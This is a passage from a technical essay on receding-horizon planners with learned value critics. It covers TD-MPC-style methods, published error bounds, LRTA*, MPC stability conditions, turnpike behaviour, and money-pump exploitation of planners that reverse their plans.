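The planner picks the action that is best for a single step followed by $T^{H-1}V^\mu$, so taking this action and then receiving $T^{H-1}V^\mu$ is worth $T^HV^\mu$, which is at least $T^{H-1}V^\mu$. The same holds in the next state, so following $\mu$ for two steps before receiving $T^{H-1}V^\mu$ is worth at least as much as following it for one, and the same is true of each further step. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of the final $T^{H-1}V^\mu$ to zero, leaving only the rewards that $\mu$ collects. Their value is $V^\mu$, so $V^\mu \ge T^HV^\mu$.

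The chain therefore starts and ends at the same value, so all its terms are equal. In particular, $V^\mu = TV^\mu$, which is Bellman's equation. Its only solution is $V^*$, so the critic is $V^*$ and the planner is optimal.

No critic can therefore exactly match the returns of a suboptimal planner that uses it. If such a planner's measured returns became its critic, its behaviour would change and the measurements would no longer be accurate. The new behaviour would be better, because planning ahead from the value of any behaviour does no worse than that behaviour, a known result that Efroni and colleagues use. In the cake example, the agent collects 1.87 without a critic, 2.27 with the value of that behaviour as its critic, and 2.2941 after another round. The optimum is 2.2942. In a finite problem, repeating the process always ends at $V^*$.

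Measuring the planner's full returns after every change would take too long, so training usually moves the critic only part of the way. The obvious shortcut is to have the planner search several steps ahead to choose an action, then update the critic using the reward received plus the old critic's value for the next state. Efroni and colleagues give an example in which this update does not bring the critic closer to $V^*$. They instead use the value that the search has already computed for the next state, $T^{H-1}\hat V$, which requires no extra computation. With a suitable starting point, each round then reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma^H$ times its previous size.

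*Soft MPCritic* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2026) trains a critic in much the same way. The planner that controls the system also computes the values from which the critic learns. When computing these values, it saves time by starting each search from an action sequence it has already found, and needs only about a tenth of the samples it uses when acting.

### A critic trained on a different policy

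The critics in TD-MPC and related methods evaluate the nominal policy, so even a perfectly accurate critic estimates the return from a course of action that the planner will not follow.

Suppose the cake-eater's nominal policy is to eat half of the remaining cake at every step, which collects 1.94 over a lifetime. With a perfect critic for this policy, the planner eats 0.233 at the first step and plans to eat 0.189 at the second. The critic's estimate for the remaining cake is based on eating half of it, 0.289, at the third step. The agent actually eats 0.179 at the second step and 0.137 at the third. It collects 2.28 over its lifetime, which is within 1% of the optimum and much better than the nominal policy. A perfect critic for a mediocre policy can therefore be very useful, although it still causes reversals.

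A trained critic has further errors, and the mismatch between planner and policy makes them harder to remove. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) call this mismatch "actor divergence" in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*. The planner gathers the data, but the critic estimates the nominal policy's value. If the policy favours actions that the planner rarely takes, the critic must extrapolate their values from little data, and later updates spread the errors to other states.

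*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small graph that has two end states, one of which the critic overrates. A planner that starts on the left looks one step ahead, finds a better route and always ends up in the other state, so the critic's error is never corrected. When the planner later starts on the right, the error leads it to the wrong end state. An agent that went wherever the critic's value was highest would have visited the overrated state early and corrected the estimate. Lin and colleagues also measured large overestimates in TD-MPC2 on simulated robots with many joints.

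Both groups try to bring the planner and the policy closer together. Sikchi and colleagues keep the planner's search near the nominal policy, while Lin and colleagues leave the planner unchanged and train the policy to stay near the planner's past actions. The self-consistency proof suggests that neither method can fully succeed until the planner and the policy are both optimal, since a critic that matched the planner exactly would have to be $V^*$.

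### How much a wrong critic can cost

Suppose the critic is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state, and the planner carries out $m$ steps of each $H$-step plan before replanning, where $m$ is called the execution stride. If the model and search are exact, the critic's errors can cause only a bounded loss, and the proof is short.

Each application of $T$ shrinks the critic's largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the score of the best plan is at least $V^*(s) - \gamma^H\varepsilon$. Part of this score stands for what happens after the first $m$ steps, and that part may be too high, by at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon$ after discounting. If the planner carried out $m$ steps and then acted optimally forever, it would therefore lose at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$. But it plans again with the same critic and may lose as much again, discounted by $m$ more steps each time. The total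 loss is at most

$$2\gamma^H\varepsilon\,\big(1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots\big) \;=\; \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

For a planner that replans at every step, the limit is $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For one that carries out all $H$ steps before replanning, the limit is smaller, $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^H)$, because it plans with the terminal value estimate only once every $H$ steps, so errors in the estimate have fewer chances to affect its actions.

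The general formula is a special case of a theorem that Scherrer and Lesner (2012) proved in other terms in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*. They study what happens when $T$ is applied repeatedly with a small error each time, and an agent cycles through the last $m$ rules this produces. A planner with an execution stride of $m$ cycles through its rules in the same way, starting with the one for $H$ steps left. If the only error is in the critic, their theorem gives the formula above. They were surprised that good behaviour is so much easier to compute when the agent cycles through rules than when it follows one fixed rule. Lesner and Scherrer (2013) extended the result to a broad family of related algorithms.

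*Plan Online, Learn Offline*, the 2018 paper that introduced the POLO planner, uses a discount of 0.99 and a horizon of 64 steps for a simulated humanoid. With these settings, replanning every step can lower the return by up to 105 times the critic's error, compared with up to 2.2 times for carrying out whole plans.

### A robot that always takes one more lap

These are only upper limits, so the gap between them might not reflect a real difference in behaviour, but an example shows that it can.

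A warehouse robot has finished its work and can dock, which gives zero reward. Docking takes it through three states, one per step: "entering the dock", "powering down" and "off". It can instead drive a lap of the warehouse, which gives a reward of −1.4 and returns it to its starting state. Docking is the best choice, so the true value of every state is zero. The critic is wrong by 1 in every state, rating "powering down" at +1 and the starting state, "entering the dock" and "off" at −1.

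With a discount of 0.9 and a horizon of three steps, the robot compares four plans.

| Plan | State after three steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dock now | Off | −0.73 |
| One lap, then dock | Powering down | −0.67 |
| Two laps, then dock | Entering the dock | −3.39 |
| Three laps | On the warehouse floor | −4.52 |

One lap followed by docking scores best because this plan happens to end in the overrated state. The robot drives the lap and returns to the floor, as predicted. It had planned to dock at this point, but when it makes a new three-step plan, driving one lap first again scores best. The same thing happens after every lap, so the robot never docks. Each lap adds a loss of 1.4, so the total discounted loss is $1.4/(1-0.9) = 14$, just under the limit of 14.6. If the robot had kept to its first plan, it would have lost 1.4.

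The same robot with the same critic docks at once with any horizon other than three steps, because at those horizons no plan with a single lap ends in "powering down". A longer horizon improves the guarantee, but extending it from two steps to three increases this robot's loss from zero to nearly the largest possible.

The same mechanism can affect agents other than this robot. Scherrer and Lesner use a chain of states in which an agent can move on without penalty or stay and incur one. They show that small errors, together with a tie broken the wrong way, can make an agent that follows one fixed rule stay forever.

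### Which planners the published bounds cover

Three papers on planning with learned critics apply the smaller limit, with $1-\gamma^H$ in the denominator, to planners that replan at every step. The robot is a counterexample, because it loses 14 and the smaller limit for its settings is 5.4.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) states the limit for a planner that executes one action and then replans. The proof compares the path the planner follows over $H$ steps with the optimal path, and assumes that the planner's path scores at least as well by the critic's measure. The originally planned path meets this assumption because the planner chose the plan with the best score, but replanning can produce a path that does not. For example, the robot's actual path of three laps scores −4.52, while the optimal path scores −0.73.

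Sikchi and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for errors in the model and the search. To keep the proof simple, they assume in their appendix that the policy "does not perform any replanning after taking its initial actions". Their theorem therefore holds for a planner that carries out whole plans, but the planner in their method replans at every step.

Lin and colleagues adopt this result for TD-MPC2 but define their planner as re-solving the problem at every step, a case the original proof leaves out. They measure the critic's error against the nominal policy's value instead of $V^*$, which adds a factor of $(1+\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma)^2$ to their own bound. At a discount of 0.9 this factor is 181, so the robot is a counterexample to the lemma they use to prove their final theorem, but not to the theorem itself.

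Changing the denominator to $1-\gamma$ repairs all three. Acting optimally after the first action of a plan is at least as good as finishing the plan and acting optimally after that, so the limit on the loss from each replanning stays the same, but the planner replans more often. Looking ahead still reduces the effect of critic errors, but by less than claimed. With POLO's settings, an agent that looks one step ahead can lose up to 198 times the critic's error. Looking 64 steps ahead lowers this limit to 105 times the error, rather than the 2.2 times that the original denominator gives.

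These results do not show that planners should generally carry out whole plans. With the critic at half the true value, the cake-eater loses 0.17 of its lifetime reward if it replans at every step and 0.24 if it carries out both planned steps first. The guaranteed limits on these losses are in the opposite order, at 18.6 and 9.8, and both are several times larger than the total reward available. The proof also assumes an exact model, whereas a real robot that carried out 64 steps without new observations would be unable to correct for a slippery floor.

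### Correcting the estimate while acting

The warehouse robot repeats its mistake because its critic never changes. Richard Korf's Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), a 1990 search method for reaching a goal at the lowest cost, updates its estimates as the agent moves. It keeps a table of estimates $h(s)$ of the remaining cost from each state $s$. At each step, the agent adds the cost of moving to each neighbouring state to that neighbour's estimate. It replaces the estimate for its current state with the lowest of these sums, then moves to the corresponding neighbour.

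Suppose a corridor has cells A, B, C and D, with a dead end at A and the goal just past D. Each move costs 1. The true distances to the goal are 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the estimates are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the estimate for A is far too low. An agent that starts at B and never changes its estimates moves to A, because the move cost plus the estimate is 2 for A and 3 for C. It then has to return to B, where it makes the same choice again, so it moves between A and B forever.

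With LRTA*, the agent also goes to A first. There it raises the estimate for A to 3, because the only move from A costs 1 and leads back to B, which has an estimate of 2. At B, the estimated total cost is now 4 through A and 3 through C, so the agent raises the estimate for B to 3 and moves to C. It reaches the goal in five moves instead of the three needed. On a second run from B with the new estimates, it takes the direct route.

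This always works in a finite space because each move raises the sum of the estimates for all states except the agent's current one, and that sum has a limit. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ at cost $c$, $h(s')$ drops out of the sum and the new estimate for $s$, $c + h(s')$, enters it, so the sum rises by exactly $c$. If no estimate starts above the true cost, none ever rises above it, because the lowest value of $c + h(s')$ among the neighbours of $s$ is then never more than the true cost from $s$. The sum therefore cannot exceed the total of the true costs, and the agent must reach the goal before the cost of its moves exceeds the difference between that total and the starting sum.

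The proof assumes a finite number of states, a route to the goal from every state, a known outcome for each move, a cost above some positive minimum for every move, and initial estimates that are not too high. If some estimates are too high but finite, the agent still reaches the goal, though it may settle on a longer route than necessary.

The agent may visit the same states repeatedly. In a space of 100 states with moves of cost 1, the true distances to the goal can add up to 4,950. An agent whose estimates all start at zero may need up to that many moves to reach a goal at most 99 moves away. If it keeps its table of estimates between runs to the same goal, its total cost beyond the shortest routes, over any number of runs, cannot exceed the total amount by which the initial estimates were too low. In the corridor, that amount is 4, and the agent's excess cost is 2.

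Related methods handle randomness and look further ahead. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the loss for one that looks $h$ steps ahead in tasks with a fixed length of $N$ steps. If each update to a stored value is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy loses at most $2N\varepsilon/h$.

With a longer lookahead, updating only the states the planner visits may not be enough, a difficulty that LRTA* avoids by looking one step ahead. If the warehouse robot updated the value of the warehouse floor after every lap, it would still never dock, because the errors that prevent docking are in the values of docking states it never enters. It would also have to update the states its search passes through, and one round of updates to all four states would be enough to make it dock. With a neural network, changing the output for one state also changes the output for others,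 so the sum in the proof could fall as well as rise, and the guarantee of arrival would no longer hold.

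## When replanning is guaranteed to do no harm

Replanning helped the cake-eater, but it left the warehouse robot worse off by nearly as much as the theory allows. Theorems from finance and control engineering give conditions under which replanning cannot leave a planner worse off. Most of them rely on the planner still being able to finish its old plan after each step, so that it should switch only to a plan that is at least as good. But the planning window moves forward with each step, so the old plan needs an extra step at the end, which may turn out worse than the planner had allowed for.

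### Plans that can stop at the horizon

Cohen and Elliott call a plan dependable if later changes never lower its value, as judged at the time the plan was made. They prove that an investor with a moving horizon makes only dependable plans, provided the investor can always sell everything at the horizon and stay out of the market afterwards.

The proof replaces the moving horizon with a fixed final date $T$, far in the future. An investor who sells everything at the horizon has no gains or losses afterwards, so wealth at $T$ equals wealth at the horizon. Maximising the value of wealth at the horizon is therefore the same as maximising its value at $T$ over plans that sell everything by the horizon. When the window moves forward, the old plan is still allowed, because it sells everything before the new horizon. The new plan must then be at least as good as the old one in every situation that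 can arise, since both are judged by the value of wealth at the same date $T$. A consistent risk measure also ranks the new plan at least as high from the start, and the same argument applies to each later change of plan.

In their risky-asset example, the investor plans to sell the asset but then keeps it. On their risk-adjusted scale, the second period is worth −2.68 and the third 2.97, so keeping the asset lowers the value over the original two-period window but raises it over all three periods. The reversal harms an investor who has to pay a bill after two periods, because that investor should go by the two-period value.

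The guarantee requires the option to quit at any time. Suppose an investment earns 1 in its first period, then −1, 5 and −20, all known in advance. An investor who looks two periods ahead plans to sell after the first period. One period later, the investor sees −1 and 5 ahead and decides to keep the investment. If it can be sold at any time, the investor sells before the fourth period and makes 5 in total, more than the planned 1. If an investment kept past the first period must be held to the end, the investor loses 15 in total.

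Cohen and Elliott apply this to risk limits. If a position passes a risk test today and the investor can sell it at any time, then the strategy the investor ends up following also passes, judged at the final date. But the proof needs a risk measure that is consistent over time, and value-at-risk, which banks used under Basel II, is not.

### Terminal costs that some controller can always reduce

A robot in the middle of a task usually can't quit for free. Control engineers get a similar guarantee by choosing the terminal value $\hat V$ so that in every state $s$ where a plan may end, some action $u$ satisfies

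$$c(s,u) + \hat V(s') \;\le\; \hat V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In words, some controller can always reduce the terminal cost by at least the cost of the step. A terminal cost with this property is called a control Lyapunov function. Grüne, in *Dynamic Programming, Optimal Control and Model Predictive Control*, traces such conditions to the 1990s and credits a paper from 2000 with making this one the standard assumption.

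Let $J_H^*(s)$ be the lowest score of any $H$-step plan from state $s$. The planner takes the first step of its best plan and arrives where it expected. The rest of the plan has a score of $J_H^*(s_t) - c(s_t,a_t)$, but it is one step too short for the new window. Adding the action $u$ at the end changes the score by $c(s_{t+H},u) + \hat V(s_{t+H+1}) - \hat V(s_{t+H})$, which by the condition is zero or less. The best new plan scores no worse than this extended old plan, so

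$$J_H^*(s_{t+1}) \;\le\; J_H^*(s_t) - c(s_t,a_t).$$

The optimal score therefore falls at every step by at least the cost of that step. Summing these inequalities shows that the planner's total cost over all steps is at most $J_H^*(s_0)$, the score of its first plan. If costs are never negative and grow with distance from the target, the planner must also approach the target, because otherwise the score would eventually drop below zero.

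Plans can still change when the condition holds. Suppose a quantity $x$ doubles at every step unless a control $u$ pushes it back, so $x' = 2x + u$, and the stage cost is $x^2 + u^2$. A terminal cost of $10x^2$ meets the condition. From $x = 1$, a planner with a two-step horizon plans to bring $x$ to 0.355 and then to 0.065, but it actually brings it to 0.355 and then to 0.126. Its first plan has a score of 4.290, while its actual total cost is 4.240 and the lowest possible cost is 4.236.

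An exact critic for any fixed policy meets the condition, because the policy's own action reduces the critic's estimate by exactly the cost of the step (with discounting, $\hat V(s')$ is multiplied by the discount). So if TD-MPC's critic were exact for its nominal policy, and its model and search were exact too, the planner would do at least as well as each plan's score, however often it reversed its plans. For example, the cake-eater with a critic for eating half of what is left collects 2.28, which is more than its first plan's score of 2.07.

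A trained critic may break the condition in some states, and one such state can be enough for replanning to do harm. The warehouse robot's critic breaks it only at "powering down", which it rates at +1 even though it rates the next state, "off", at −1. If it rated "powering down" at −0.9 or lower, the condition would hold everywhere and the robot would dock at once.

The condition also limits the loss from an inaccurate critic, because it makes the critic pessimistic, meaning that its estimates never exceed what the planner can achieve. *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers* (Grüne and Rantzer, 2007) proves that if such a terminal cost exceeds the true optimal cost by at most $\eta$, the planner's total cost over its whole run exceeds the optimum by at most $\eta$, provided its plans end in the region where the condition holds. With discounting, the same reasoning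 limits the loss to $\gamma^H\varepsilon$ for a critic that is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. With POLO's settings, this bound is $0.53\varepsilon$, compared with $105\varepsilon$ for a critic that can err in either direction. For stabilisation problems close to the target, *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control* (Kunisch and Pfeiffer, 2018) finds that the effect of an approximate terminal cost shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows.

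The guarantee covers only cost, and a planner can keep its cost low without completing its task. The agent with the moving deadline meets the condition because staying at the goal has zero cost. Its total effort cost is only 0.11, compared with the 0.2 it planned, but it never arrives. For a JEPA planner whose robot can stand still, the inequality guarantees only that the predicted final distance to the goal never rises, so the robot could still put off arriving forever.

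### Long horizons without a terminal cost

Suitable terminal costs are hard to find, and many methods also require each plan to end in a particular region. This requirement generally shrinks the set of states from which the planner can start, as Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*. They study goods moving through a network with limited storage and transport, and use no terminal cost.

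Without one, the extra step at the end of the old plan adds its full cost, so the optimal score may not fall by as much as the planner has just paid. Grüne and Rantzer use a relaxed inequality, in which it falls by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that cost:

$$J_H^*(s_{t+1}) \;\le\; J_H^*(s_t) - \alpha\, c(s_t,a_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Adding this up over time shows that the planner pays at most $1/\alpha$ times the optimal cost.

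A long horizon makes $\alpha$ close to 1 if problems are never much more expensive to fix than to put up with for one step. More exactly, suppose that for every horizon the best plan costs at most $B$ times the cheapest possible cost of a single step from the same state. At each point in the plan, the remaining steps then cost at most $B-1$ times the current one, so the cost still to come shrinks by a factor of at least $(B-1)/B$ per step. By the end of a long plan there is almost nothing left to pay, and one more step adds little. Working this through gives

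$$\alpha = 1 - (B-1)^2\left(\frac{B-1}{B}\right)^{H-2}.$$

For the doubling system, $B$ is 4.24 and the formula guarantees success for horizons of 11 steps or more. A sharper formula, which Grüne's survey gives and Schurig and colleagues use, lowers this to seven. Three steps are actually enough, and the planner's cost is then only 2% above the optimum. With two steps, it holds $x$ at its starting value forever and incurs the same cost at every step.

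Grüne and Rantzer also work through this system, and list horizons of 12, 16 and 23 steps for staying within 50%, 10% and 1% of the optimal cost. However, the control sequence behind these figures does not bring $x$ to zero in their system. It takes $x$ from 1 to 1, then 1.5, then 2.75. With the correct $B$, their theorem requires 15, 20 and 28 steps. They say their estimates may not be tight.

*Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizons* (2012) extends the relaxed inequality to planners that execute several steps before replanning. In this version, $\alpha$ depends on both the horizon and the number of steps executed before each replan.

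Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, use the relaxed inequality to build a terminal cost by multiplying the costs in the last part of the horizon by a weight of at least $1/\alpha$. Near the target, the optimal cost of that last part falls by at least $\alpha$ times the stage cost at each step, so the weighted cost falls by at least the full stage cost, as the Lyapunov condition requires. For the doubling system with a three-step tail, $\alpha$ is 12/13, so a weight of 13/12 is enough. Larger weights extend the guarantee to more starting states.

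The results so far assume an exact model, and most assume no discounting. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) allows for both a wrong model and a discount $\gamma$. Its $\alpha$ is 1 minus three terms: $B(1-\gamma)$ for discounting, about $B^2e^{-H/B}$ for the limited horizon, and an amount that grows with the model's error. If $\alpha$ is positive, the system settles at the target. Discounting lowers $\alpha$ because it makes postponing a problem more attractive.

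They test this on a simulated pendulum balanced upright, for which $B$ is about 9.6. Multiplying $B$ by one minus the discount gives 0.48 for a discount of 0.95 and 0.96 for a discount of 0.9, against a limit of 1. Although discounting reduces this margin, the pendulum tolerates a larger model error at 0.95 than without discounting, because errors later in the plan count for less. Earlier guarantees weakened as the horizon grew, because small model errors build up over a long prediction. For the model error in their example, the new guarantee holds at any horizon of 45 steps or more.

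That error is only about 1.5 millionths relative to the size of the state and control. The theorem also requires the model to be exact at the target and its error elsewhere to stay in proportion to the distance from it. Moldenhauer and colleagues say their limits may be fairly conservative, but it would still be hard to show that a neural world model trained on camera images meets such a requirement.

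### Binges that never happen

Many planners have no target state. For example, a factory's stage cost may be the money it spends, and the planner must find the best long-run way of operating. In many such problems, the best plans have a shape that economists call a turnpike. The plan moves to the best steady state, stays near it for most of the horizon and then leaves. For any fixed positive distance, the number of steps the plan spends farther than that from the steady state has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the horizon.

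Suppose a farmer has a pond with 30 fish. The fish left after each year's catch double in number by the next year, up to the pond's capacity of 100. The farmer plans six years ahead to maximise the total catch and gives no value to fish left at the end.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made in year 1 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
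| Plan made in year 2 | | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Actual catch | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Every plan has the farmer empty the pond in its final year, but because the farmer replans each year, that year is always five years away. The farmer catches 50 fewer fish over the first six years than the first plan called for, but can catch 50 a year forever. A farmer who carried out all six years of the plan before replanning would have no fish left.

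In the pond, the planned binge has no effect on the earlier years. Grüne explains that in general such a binge has a small effect, so the planner settles near the best steady state and does slightly worse than it could at every step. The gap shrinks as the horizon grows. A suitable terminal value can remove it. This value need not be a full Lyapunov function, which Zanon and Grüne (2026) describe as usually very difficult to find. They point to earlier work showing that a linear terminal cost, which amounts to a fixed price per unit, is enough under some conditions. In the pond, valuing each fish left at the end at more than half a caught fish would eliminate the binge, and the farmer would then keep to every plan.

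### A robot that never parks

When a planner with no terminal cost fails to reach its target, engineers usually lengthen the horizon. Müller and Worthmann (2017), in *Quadratic costs do not always work in MPC*, proved that this can fail for one of the simplest vehicles, a robot with two driven wheels that can roll forwards and backwards and turn on the spot but cannot move sideways. They used the standard stage cost, a weighted sum of the squared errors in position and angle and the squared controls. However long the horizon, there are starting points close to the target from which the robot never moves.

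Suppose the robot faces the right way but stands a small distance $y$ to the side of its parking spot. To shift sideways, it has to turn a little, drive a little, turn back and reverse. If it turns and drives by an amount of size $\varepsilon$, it moves sideways by only about $\varepsilon^2$. Over a horizon of length $T$, this reduces the cost of being off-target by roughly $2yT\varepsilon^2$. The manoeuvre adds a cost of some constant times $\varepsilon^2$, so if $yT is small enough, no manoeuvre of this kind lowers the total cost, whatever its size. A longer horizon brings the robot closer before it gets stuck, but it still stops some distance from the spot.

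In this case the planner is perfectly consistent. It plans to stay where it is, does so, and makes the same plan again. *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to cars and to robots pulling one or two trailers.

The relaxed inequality does not rule this out, because no single $B$ works for the robot. Standing still has a cost of about $y^2$ per unit of time, while correcting the error takes turns and drives of size $\sqrt{y}$, which have a cost of about $y$. The ratio of the second cost to the first is about $1/y$, which grows without limit as $y$ approaches zero.

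The remedy is a stage cost that uses fourth powers for the controls and for the errors the robot can correct directly, but keeps the square for the sideways error. The manoeuvre's cost is then about $y^2$, and the ratio stays bounded. Worthmann, Mehrez and colleagues prove in *Model Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots without Stabilizing Constraints and Costs* that a controller with this kind of stage cost brings the robot to its target without a terminal cost, given a long enough horizon. *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity* (2019) derives the same stage cost from a more general theory. Rosenfelder and colleagues give a procedure for designing such costs for other vehicles and test some of the results on real robots, including one with a trailer.

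### Keeping the old plan unless the new one is better

These guarantees also assume that the planner always finds the best plan. A planner that searches by sampling may miss it and could replace a good plan with a worse one. Starting the search from the old plan, as TD-MPC does, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Suboptimal MPC checks each new plan before accepting it. The planner extends the rest of its old plan by one step, scores it from the state it has actually reached, and switches to a new plan only if the new one scores at least as well. The proof that the score falls requires nothing else of the new plan. So with an exact model and a terminal cost that meets the Lyapunov condition, the total cost still never exceeds the first plan's score, even if no later search finds anything useful. However, the total cost is no longer guaranteed to be near the optimum, because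 a poor first plan sets a high bound.

The check doesn't help if the terminal cost breaks the condition. After its first lap, the warehouse robot could finish its old plan by docking. But when extended to three steps, that plan now ends in "off" and scores slightly worse than another lap followed by docking. The robot therefore accepts the new plan and drives another lap.

Bertsekas's fortified rollout avoids this by comparing complete plans. The method applies to problems with predictable outcomes and a definite end. The planner starts with a full plan from a simple rule of thumb, such as always driving to the nearest delivery address. At each step it tries the possible next actions, completes each one with the same rule and adds up the actual losses to the end. It changes its stored plan only if it finds one with a lower total loss, so the final loss is never higher than that of the rule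 of thumb alone. If the warehouse robot had stored "one lap, then dock" as a complete plan, it would have compared a remaining loss of zero with a loss of 1.4 for another lap, and docked.

Simulating every option to the end takes more computation than stopping at a critic's estimate, and it is impossible for a task with no end. Both safeguards also rely on the model's predictions. If a world model wrongly predicts a gap in a wall, the route through the gap will look better than the old plan, and the robot will switch to it.

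## What an outsider needs to profit from plan reversals

A planner's reversals can help or hurt the planner itself. An outsider who can predict a reversal may also profit from it, by getting the planner to commit to its current plan and then charging for release once the planner wants to leave it. This would be a money pump. Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, not to predict who will actually lose money.

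### The argument and its premises

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. The candidate also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges $20 per swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the original offer back and is $60 poorer.

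Gustafsson needs several premises to conclude from this loss that the agent is irrational. An agent that prefers one thing to another must be willing to pay at least a little for it. Its choice at any point should depend only on the outcomes it can still reach. Knowingly paying for something it could have kept for free is irrational. Rationality can't depend on luck, so preferences that would force such a payment in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even if nobody ever meets a dean who makes these offers. Finally, the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

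Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last, which excludes plan reversals. This restriction is sensible because someone who buys tea, stops liking it and pays to swap it for coffee has lost money without making a mistake. Criticising a planner for reversing its plans requires a premise about how plans should relate to later choices.

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Peter Hammond considers rules that pick acceptable actions at every choice point of every finite decision tree. Grilo (2026) explains his premises in plain language in a summary of the same title. Hammond requires that what the rule recommends for the rest of a tree doesn't depend on how the agent got there, and that only consequences matter, so if two trees make the same consequences achievable, the agent must end up with the same ones in both.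 It follows that the agent's behaviour ranks all prospects without gaps or cycles, and that mixing two prospects with a third in the same proportion never reverses their order. If small changes in the odds also never cause abrupt changes in what is acceptable, the agent maximises expected utility. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), Hammond warns that agents who follow the main alternatives to expected utility may revise their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened in the meantime", and compares this to Strotz's problem.

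The cake-eater with no terminal value does not satisfy all of these premises. Its choice at each step depends on how much cake is left, not on how it got there. But the shape of the decision tree affects how it divides the cake. It finishes the cake in two bites if it must fix its whole schedule at the first step, but always saves some if it picks from the same possible schedules one bite at a time. An outsider who can change when it must commit could therefore charge it for that change.

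Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument as a requirement that an agent avoid consequences it could have predicted it would regret. He excludes regrets that arise because the agent has to analyse its problem with a bounded decision tree. A receding-horizon planner uses a bounded tree by design, so the argument may not apply to it. But anyone who reads the cake-eater's code can predict its reversal, even though the reversal lies outside the tree it searches.

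### Selling the cake-eater its own plan

The scheme takes two trades. After the cake-eater's first bite, the outsider offers it a crumb for signing a binding contract to follow its own plan at the next step. It already plans to eat the remaining 0.4475 at that step, so it expects to lose nothing by signing and accepts. At the second step, its planning window has moved, and it would rather eat 0.247 and save the rest. The outsider then offers to release it from the contract in exchange for an amount $p$ of cake.

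With $w$ of cake left, honouring the contract scores $\sqrt{w}$ over the new window. A released planner splits what it has left after paying in its usual proportion, which scores $\sqrt{1.81\,(w-p)}$. The highest price it will accept makes the two equal:

$$1.81\,(w-p) = w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.81}{1.81}\,w = 0.4475 \times 0.4475 = 0.200.$$

After giving up cake for its release, the cake-eater is as free as it was before it signed, but has 45% less cake. It could have kept that freedom without giving up any cake by not signing.

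A critic changes the price. The best score from dividing $w$ among several uses is $\sqrt{Sw}$, where $S$ is the sum of their squared weights. With the critic at half the true value, those squares are 1 for the bite now, 0.81 for the next bite and 0.8633 for the leftovers, so $S = 2.6733$. The planner has 0.6259 of cake at the second step. The contract obliges it to eat 0.3030 and leaves 0.3229, which together score $0.5505 + 0.7351 = 1.2855$ (before rounding), while a free choice scores 1.2936. The top price is therefore

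$$p = 0.6259 - \frac{1.2855^2}{2.6733} = 0.008.$$

| Critic as a share of the true value | Cake left at step 2 | Planned bite | Preferred bite | Top price of release | Outsider's total if it repeats the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no critic) | 0.4475 | 0.4475 | 0.247 | 0.200 | 27% of the cake |
| 0.5 | 0.626 | 0.303 | 0.234 | 0.008 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.00006 | 0.03% |
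| 1 (exact) | 0.810 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0 | 0 |

The price shrinks much faster than the critic's error. Between the half-value critic and the 90% critic, the error falls by a factor of five and the price by a factor of about 120. The planner pays for the difference in score between the bite it planned and the bite it now prefers. The score is almost flat near the best bite, so missing it by a small amount $d$ lowers the score by only about a constant times $d^2$. Once the critic is nearly right, $d$ is roughly proportional to the critic's error, so cutting the error tenfold cuts the price about a hundredfold. A longer horizon has the same effect. With ten steps and no critic, the price is also about 0.00006.

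If the outsider repeats the scheme at every step and always charges the top price, the planner without a critic collects 1.35 over its life instead of 1.87. It would have collected the same 1.35 by keeping to its first plan, so the outsider takes the entire gain from replanning.

### Foresight, resolve and refusal

The cake-eater signs because it is naive, meaning that it ignores its own later replanning. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account when it plans. If the cake-eater predicted its next replanning, it would see that signing and then buying release leaves it a second bite of 0.137 instead of 0.247, so it would turn down the crumb.

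An outsider can profit from some agents even when they foresee every offer. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that works on such agents. In the version in Gustafsson's book, a dean first asks a candidate for a payment to make no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate professorship, and if the candidate refuses again, the assistant professorship. The candidate knows that they would accept the assistant post at the last stage, and so would take the associate post at the stage before. They therefore pay at the start to keep the full professorship, because refusing would lead to their becoming an associate professor.

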